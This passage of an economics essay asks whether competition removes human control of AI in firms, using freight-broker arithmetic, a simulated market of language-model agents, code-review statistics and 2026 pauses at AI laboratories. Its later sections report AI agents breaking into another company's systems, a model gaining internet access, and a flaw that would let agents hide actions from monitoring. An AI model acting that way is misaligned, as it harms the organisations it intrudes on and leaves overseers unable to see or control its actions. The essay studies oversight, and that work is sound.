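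The three can work at very different speeds. Suppose that freight brokers with 10 percent of the market's sales let AI sign contracts alone, while the rest have a person approve each contract. If the first group's sales grow 3 percent a year relative to the others', it will need about 74 years to reach half the market. Now suppose instead that the brokers are equal in size and that, every year, each broker that still requires approval looks at one other broker at random and drops the requirement if that broker has dropped it. The share without approval rises from 10 percent to 19, then to 34, and passes half in the third year. If every manager becomes convinced that approval has no future, it could disappear within months.

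Exit depends on what firms earn, including rare losses, whereas imitation depends on what managers can see. Suppose dropping approval saves a broker 30,000 dollars a year but leads to a loss of 1 million dollars about once in 20 years. The loss averages 50,000 dollars a year, so the broker is worse off without approval. Yet after three years, 86 percent of the brokers that dropped it will have had no such loss and will look more successful than rivals that kept it. Imitation can therefore spread a practice that exit would later remove.

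Anticipation depends only on what managers believe, but it can make their beliefs come true. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so a company that automates entry-level jobs also stops training the people who could later check its AI. If most companies do this, experienced reviewers become scarce and expensive even for companies that want to keep them. As a remedy, the paper suggests using AI to make experimentation cheaper, so that institutions can find talented people faster.

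A study like Pager's could compare the closure rates of firms with and without human control. Finding no difference would be evidence against exit as the mechanism, but human control could still be disappearing through imitation or anticipation.

### A market of language models

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran selection on actual AI agents. Each market contained 20 agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced by a new agent, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

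In one market, Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they did not penalize mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token they wrote (a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word). In a control group with no money, they replaced two agents at random in each round. They ran each version ten times.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
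|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money, agents that wrote less went bankrupt less often, but they also made more mistakes, because the model needs to write out its steps to multiply large numbers. None of the agents could have decided to become careless, since they never learned the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory. In eight of the ten markets that charged for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from one original agent.

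The control group helps separate the effects of selection from those of rewording. Its accuracy also rose, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. Rewording alone may therefore explain part of the improvement in the market with fines, but it cannot explain why accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens.

The experiment shows how competition can remove a quality that costs money and that customers don't pay for, even if nobody wanted to remove it. Human control could be such a quality. But Pilgrim and colleagues built most of the selection argument's premises into the design. New agents always came from profitable ones, and the payment rule never changed.

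The market also kept going at a loss. In the last round with charges for tokens, the average agent paid 160 units to earn 100. The best of these agents passed on their instructions because the others did worse, just as the fastest runner wins Alchian's race even if everyone loafs. In a real trade, so many losses would drive firms out, and no new ones would replace them until the price rose. Customers who had to pay more might then start asking whether the answers were correct.

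### What exact copying changes

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations hardly evolve, because they vary and undergo selection but cannot replicate themselves. When a successful company sets up a new one, the new company may have none of the qualities that made the first successful. If good companies could clone themselves, Branwen reasons, their descendants would have taken over every industry by now. Instead, large differences in efficiency persist. Software does not have this problem, since a copy of the game-playing program AlphaZero plays as well as the original.

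The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the same idea to companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argued that people think too much about how intelligent a single AI will be and overlook that AIs can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". A company whose best manager is a program could put that manager in charge of every branch. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that people compete for a limited number of promotions, whereas a successful AI can fill any number of posts at once.

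Exact copying largely solves the inheritance problem Winter identified, because even a practice with many parts no longer picks up mistakes as it spreads. But copying a firm's software does not copy its customers, contracts, location or reputation.

Copying an AI preserves its restrictions as accurately as its skills. If an AI must ask a person before spending more than 10,000 dollars, each copy must ask too. But the company cannot copy the person who answers. If one person can supervise 50 AI agents, a company with 1,000 agents must find and train 20 supervisors. A rival without supervisors can grow faster, at least until its agents make expensive mistakes.

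But the most profitable behavior may not stay the most profitable once it is copied. Suppose a program finds underpriced freight contracts worth 1 million dollars a year and costs 30,000 dollars a year to run. The first broker to use it makes 970,000 dollars. If 50 brokers use identical copies and share the contracts equally, each gets 20,000 dollars from them and loses 10,000 after running costs. Exact copying makes these losses arrive sooner. Once every broker uses the same program, competition among them can no longer favor one program over another.

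Copying also does not change which traits selection favors. In the experiment with arithmetic problems, more accurate copying would have preserved the short, wrong answers even better. If a system spread because it did well on benchmarks or hid its mistakes, its copies will do the same.

Copying does not get rid of luck either. A system may attract imitators only because its first users were lucky, as might the habits of the longest-lasting players in Borel's coin game. Branwen points out that companies learn especially little from bankruptcy, because it gives them a single piece of information about billions of decisions. If a freight broker fails after dropping human approval, its rivals cannot tell whether that decision, a bad accountant or a new regulation caused the failure.

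Where results come quickly, identical copies can make such comparisons easier. The baker described earlier needed 100 days to compare two daily quantities of bread. A chain of 100 similar bakeries run by the same software could try each quantity in 50 of them and get an equally precise answer in one day. But running more copies does not show how the software will behave in a crisis that has not happened yet, and if the software has a serious flaw, the crisis will expose it in every copy at once.

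### Owners, voters and the number of competitors

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that everyone would lose power, because someone would still own the companies. An owner could let AI run a company without any oversight and collect the profit, so competition gives AI systems no particular reason to own companies themselves. A few people would probably end up with great wealth and power. The post guesses that a world where AI does what its developers want but all people lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

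This criticism leaves the claim about firms mostly intact. An owner who exercises no oversight has already given up human control inside the firm and keeps only the right to its profits. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that wealth alone would protect such owners for long. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* imagines monkeys that own index funds in an economy run by humans. The humans who ignore the monkeys' interests grow faster than those who protect them, and eventually the monkeys have to sell their forest and go broke paying rent.

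The two sides also disagree about how much it would help if AI reliably did what people wanted. In the critics' view, owners and politicians could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and change course. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, responded to similar optimism in an interview with Robert Wiblin by saying that ordinary competition would still create a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI. One possible reason is that firms would have to pay to find out whether their AI was trustworthy, and those that skipped the checks could move faster.

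*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers the worry by arguing that governments could tax AI and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and that people would keep the power to vote and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues had already objected that this shifts the burden to the state just as the state's need for its citizens is declining. Voters' ability to protect themselves would therefore depend on how early they acted.

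Another answer is that people can give up decisions without giving up power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and rules. They would be permanently disempowered only if they lost their influence and had no realistic way to regain it. A freight company's owners might never see the company's contracts but still be able to replace the AI that signs them. Evidence that firms are dropping human approval would not show that their owners had lost this ability.

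*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The spending figures that Kulveit and colleagues use give one reason to doubt this. If people lost their wages and no other income replaced them, companies would lose many customers, and some could no longer afford to invest in better AI.

The critics also question how strong competition would be. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that only a few companies and countries lead in AI, so they might agree on limits fairly easily. Firms with little competition can also more easily afford costly commitments. But a few developers may supply thousands of firms that compete fiercely with one another. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which firms automate more than is good even for firms as a group, because each ignores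 the consumer spending lost when workers are laid off. In the model, the problem is worst in industries with many small firms, not among the dominant technology companies. Every firm gains by automating whatever the others do, so firms would break a voluntary agreement to hold back.

That model is about layoffs, not human control, and it contains no selection, since all its firms are identical and exist for a single period. But it shows why having few AI developers would not by itself reduce the pressure on the firms that use their systems. The developers could reduce that pressure by requiring every customer to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, provided no competing developer offered the same AI without that condition.

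*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the strongest case for the view it criticizes. It describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI developers, hundreds of companies that adapt their systems, and several rival groups of countries. Firms gain a large advantage from AI that pursues its own aims some of the time, and people adopt beliefs that justify allowing this. Those who object keep their property rights, but they use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks relative to that of owners who are willing to give up control.

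## What selection implies for a firm that pays for human control of AI

How quickly owners who pay for human control would lose ground depends on its net cost, which is what it costs the firm minus the losses it prevents and the revenue it brings in. If the net cost is negative, a profit maximizer keeps people in charge, and selection favors firms that do the same. Writers who expect competition to remove human control usually take for granted that the net cost is positive.

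### The break-even for one firm

Suppose a freight broker has revenue of 10 million dollars a year. An AI system finds loads and drafts contracts, and a person must approve each contract. The reviewers' wages total 120,000 dollars a year. While contracts wait for approval, some loads go to faster rivals, which costs the broker 50,000 in profit. The AI also cannot book loads at night, because nobody is there to approve the contracts, and this costs another 30,000. Approval therefore costs 200,000 dollars a year, or 2 percent of revenue.

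In return, approval cuts the yearly chance that the AI will sign thousands of contracts the broker cannot honor from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The damage would equal two years' revenue, or 20 million dollars. Approval therefore prevents an average of 300,000 dollars of damage a year, so a broker who would bear all the damage should pay up to 3 percent of revenue for it. If shippers and truckers would bear two thirds of the damage, approval is worth only 1 percent of revenue to the broker.

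| Dollars a year | Broker bears all the damage | Broker bears a third |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of approval | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Broker's expected losses avoided | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Net cost of control | −100,000 | 100,000 |
| Other people's expected losses avoided | 0 | 200,000 |

In the last column, approval still prevents damage worth more than it costs, but it lowers the broker's profit. Competition selects brokers by their profits, so it works against approval here. Harm to other people affects selection only if the broker has to pay for it.

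Documents written for investors also give little attention to harm that falls on others. The AI laboratory Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to tell investors what could hurt their investment, so it concentrates on the damage the company itself would bear.

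For very large disasters, even a third may be too high. If the broker's company is worth 5 million dollars, limited liability caps its owners' loss at that amount, a quarter of the damage. Approval is then worth at most 75,000 dollars a year to them, even if the disaster would be ten times as large.

Insurance can make the broker's share of the risk easier to see. If an insurer covers that third and can check whether people approve the contracts, a fair premium is about 133,000 dollars without approval and 33,000 with it. The saving is the same 100,000 as before, but it now appears in the accounts every year. Without insurance, a single year would provide little evidence even with 100 brokers of each kind, because we would expect two disasters among the brokers without approval and one or none among those with it. After ten years, we would expect about 20 and 5.

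Such insurance may be hard to get. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that its insurance might not be adequate.

Customers could also make up the difference. If shippers paid 1 percent more for contracts that a person had approved, the broker that bears a third of the damage would break even. Like the buyers who wanted certified suppliers, shippers would need to be able to tell which contracts a person had approved and have a reason to want that approval.

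### When control costs more than it returns

Suppose customers pay nothing extra, so approval still costs the broker a net 100,000 dollars a year. The broker has 5 million dollars of capital and would earn 10 percent on it without approval, but earns 8 percent with it. By the earlier arithmetic for equally patient owners without outside capital, a broker that keeps approval would see its funds halve relative to those of a rival without approval about every 38 years. If the net cost were 5 percent of revenue, it would take the whole profit, and the broker's relative funds would halve every seven years.

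Blume and Easley's growth theorem thus predicts that approval will disappear if three conditions hold. First, the two brokers must have the same technology apart from approval, because a careful broker with better software may grow faster despite its reviewers. Second, approval must remain less profitable as more brokers drop it. If a few disasters frightened shippers, the remaining brokers with approval might be able to charge more. Third, selection must have enough time to work before the technology changes, and AI systems have recently changed every few months.

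According to other results, human approval can last. An owner who uses her own money can accept the lower return, and an unusually patient one can even keep pace with her rivals. A firm with market power can pay for control out of its profits. In the bankruptcy models, a firm that gives up some average profit for steadier results can outlast a more profitable one. Approval that prevents rare disasters can help a firm survive in the same way, although rivals may hold most of the market before it prevents one.

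Strategic delegation is less helpful here than it might seem. A rival that competes on quantity will produce more if it expects a careful firm to produce less, and in the example where firms competed on price, a real increase in cost always lowered the firm's profit. A firm that wants to pay for human control therefore needs patient owners, sympathetic investors or willing customers more than it needs its rivals to know about its commitment.

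### AI that works faster than its reviewers

Suppose the AI takes 90 minutes to find a load and draft a contract, and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. The next table shows what happens as the AI gets faster while approval still takes 10 minutes.

| AI's time per contract | Total time with approval | Speed of an unreviewed rival |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 100 minutes | 1.1 times as fast |
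| 9 minutes | 19 minutes | 2.1 times as fast |
| 54 seconds | 10.9 minutes | 12 times as fast |

If shippers don't mind waiting, a fall in the AI's cost need not change the decision to keep human approval. Suppose approving a contract takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, which costs 10 dollars and prevents an average of 12 dollars in losses. If the AI's cost per contract falls from 90 dollars to 1, approval rises from a tenth of the total cost to about nine tenths, making it an obvious target for cost-cutting managers. But it still saves the firm an average of 2 dollars per contract, after paying for the reviewer.

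Competition for loads that go to whoever answers first could reverse the calculation. A ten-minute delay hardly matters when every broker takes over an hour, but it may lose a broker almost every such load when rivals take a minute. The supply of reviewers could also reverse it. A broker that signs 100 times as many contracts needs 100 times as many hours of approval, and if all brokers expand, reviewers' wages will rise.

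The third is accuracy. If each mistake costs 1,200 dollars and the AI's error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, approval prevents losses of only 2.40 dollars per contract and no longer pays. This is a good reason to review less, provided the firm's records include the mistakes that matter most. The firm can learn from a thousand correct contracts that routine errors are rare, but it can learn little from them about a disaster that might occur once in 50 years.

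A firm can also keep human review for only some contracts. If the riskiest tenth of contracts accounts for 80 percent of expected losses, reviewing only those costs 1 dollar per contract, averaged over all contracts, and prevents 9.60 dollars in losses. On the same basis, reviewing the rest costs another 9 dollars and prevents 2.40 dollars in losses. Selection would therefore favor brokers that review only the riskiest contracts, assuming they can identify them.

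OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, monitors its own AI agents in a similar way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), software inspects everything an agent writes and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this system adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The cost of staff depends on the number of alerts. If agents do ten times as much and the rate of false alarms stays the same, people will have ten times as many false alarms to investigate.

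### What happened to code review

Software companies provide some of the best evidence on the cost of human control because they keep records of who reviewed each change. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

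The company reached that goal in the tenth month. It was then producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Although the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, because the total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level. To keep reviewing 89 percent without giving each reviewer more work, the company would have needed about 3.1 times as many reviewers.

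Review was also becoming expensive relative to the AI. In April 2026, the company spent 856 dollars per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, and the average developer produced 44 pull requests, so the tool cost about 19 dollars per pull request. If a reviewer's time costs 100 dollars an hour, a 12-minute review costs 20 dollars.

AI-authored pull requests also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

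The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which could mean that the reviews it skipped would have prevented few mistakes. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems, and a company can go years without the kind of failure that review is most valuable for preventing. The company was unusually keen on AI, with no limit on what developers could spend, so other companies may have changed less.

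None of this required a firm to close. A manager set a target that counted merged pull requests, and skipping a review did not lower the count. The language models in the simulated market similarly became careless because they earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Human review is also declining in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects run by 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. But that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For people who ran fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in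 use, to below 30 percent. These people's changes therefore already got less review than most before the agents arrived.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Changes from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Many open-source projects have no profits to maximize, so a shortage of reviewers' time can weaken human control even without competition for customers.

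### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

There is much less evidence on what failures cost. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the total damage or of who paid for it, so outsiders cannot calculate its break-even.

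OpenAI's response gives some idea of the expense and delay that control involves. In August, it announced that it had paused one kind of training on models intended for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security reported that the stricter security requirements had caused "significant costs and delays". In September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed the training 11 days later, on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

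These pauses do not show that OpenAI gave up profit for safety. After the July attack, another failure could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so a profit maximizer might have paused too. The pauses also do not show that the control worked. As The Straits Times reported, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

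Anthropic once promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The newsletter Memorandum describes a "dual condition" in the new policy, under which Anthropic would consider a pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material.

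This is closest to anticipation, one of the three ways a practice can disappear. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, so it was not about to close. Kaplan argued that if Anthropic stopped, less careful developers would take the lead. Firms that compete on quantity respond this way when they learn that a rival will hold back. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration, but this does not show that Meta sped up because OpenAI slowed down.

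Delaying a model's release could be expensive. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. If a model sells well for only six months before a rival's model overtakes it, a two-week delay can take up a thirteenth of that period. The company would lose less revenue if customers kept using its older models in the meantime.

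Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reported. It also warned that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can't infer from these warnings which effect is larger.

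When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. This sounds stricter than the February policy. But such a promise is easy to keep until it requires a long delay, and by then a rival may be ahead.

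### Investors' money

Friedman thought firms that didn't maximize returns could continue only with outside resources. AI laboratories have raised enormous amounts of outside money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Anthropic then received about $79 billion from its share offering, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reported another $26 billion from companies including Nvidia and Google.

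This money did not mainly cover losses from selling AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, and an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss came from an accounting charge that grew as Anthropic's valuation rose.

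Anthropic needs investors mainly because it has committed about $900 billion to computing power and data centers. Even if it still had the $131 billion, all the money it had raised would cover only about a quarter of that commitment. Future revenue may pay for much of the rest, but a laboratory that investors stopped funding would have to grow more slowly.

Friedman's exception therefore applies to the laboratories' growth more than to their day-to-day survival. Whether costly control lasts depends largely on investors' beliefs about it, as in Blume and Easley's model with outside capital. Investors may prefer a careful laboratory if they fear a disaster, or a fast one if they fear falling behind. If their forecasts are wrong, they can fund the less profitable laboratory for years.

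Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount its shares. A price 5 percent lower would have cost Anthropic about $4 billion in the offering. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day, but nobody knows what the company would have been worth without its public purpose.

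According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), public shareholders have no voice in how Anthropic is run, and the founders keep control. This protects a costly commitment to human control from a hostile takeover, but it also means that shareholders cannot stop the founders from abandoning it. Investors can still refuse to buy more shares, which would matter if Anthropic needed to raise money again.

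Little of this is evidence of selection yet. Nine months passed between Anthropic's new policy and its listing, and neither company closed. Suppose two laboratories start with equal sales, and human control slows one laboratory's growth by 20 percent a year relative to the other. After nine months, the slower one would have about 47 percent of their combined sales. Nobody could detect that change in an industry where Anthropic's revenue grew 145 percent in one quarter and 45 percent in the next.

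OpenAI's experience is also ambiguous. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said that OpenAI had told investors its growth sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra. The launch came between OpenAI's two pauses. Customers may have wanted the new model despite the pauses, because the pauses made them trust it more, or without knowing about the pauses. A handful of laboratories with different products cannot support the kind of comparison that economists made among thousands of Austrian start-ups. These events are better evidence of how executives respond to the competition they expect than of selection.

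### A duty that binds every competitor

If every broker must have a person approve its contracts, approval no longer puts any of them at a disadvantage, because a rival can't win loads by skipping the ten-minute wait. In the example, each broker's costs rise by about 2 percent of revenue, so their prices rise by roughly 2 percent and shippers buy slightly less. A broker that would have required approval anyway earns the same return as the others, and its owners no longer need unusual patience.

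The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind by requiring companies to make human oversight possible for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the European Commission proposed to postpone. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final law delays the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These duties would probably not cover the freight broker's contracts, and they do not specify when AI laboratories must pause training.

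Such a duty does not end selection, because firms still compete to comply as cheaply as possible. Suppose one recruitment company's reviewers spend ten minutes checking each decision by its AI, while another's click "approve" after five seconds. If inspectors look only for a person's approval, the second company has lower costs and can take customers from the first. Competition would then remove the checking, even though a person still approved each decision. The growing share of code reviews without a written comment suggests this could happen easily, although a reviewer may read code carefully and have nothing to say.

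Making firms pay for the damage they cause gives them a stronger reason to check properly. If the freight broker had to pay for all the harm it caused, approval would again be worth up to 3 percent of its revenue, but only if it prevented disasters. Liability alone cannot achieve this when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, but compulsory insurance could. Even for a broker with little capital, full coverage of a 20-million-dollar loss would cost about 400,000 dollars a year without effective approval and 100,000 with it. The insurer would have to tell real checking from a quick click, and would have more reason to find out than an inspector who bears none of the loss.

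A duty also needs enforcement. If the broker that bears a third of the damage ignores a rule requiring approval, it saves 200,000 dollars a year in costs and adds 100,000 to its expected losses, for a net gain of 100,000. If inspectors catch one offender in 20 each year, the fine must be at least 2 million dollars to remove that gain. With a smaller fine, brokers that follow the rule would bear a cost that others avoid, and selection would again favor firms without human control.

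The postponement creates the same problem temporarily. If a recruitment company hired reviewers to be ready by August 2026, its rivals can do without them for 16 months after that date. If the reviewers cost 200,000 dollars a year, the company will spend about 267,000 dollars more than those rivals before the duty takes effect. It can recover that money only if customers pay for the reviews or the reviewers prevent losses that the company itself would have borne.
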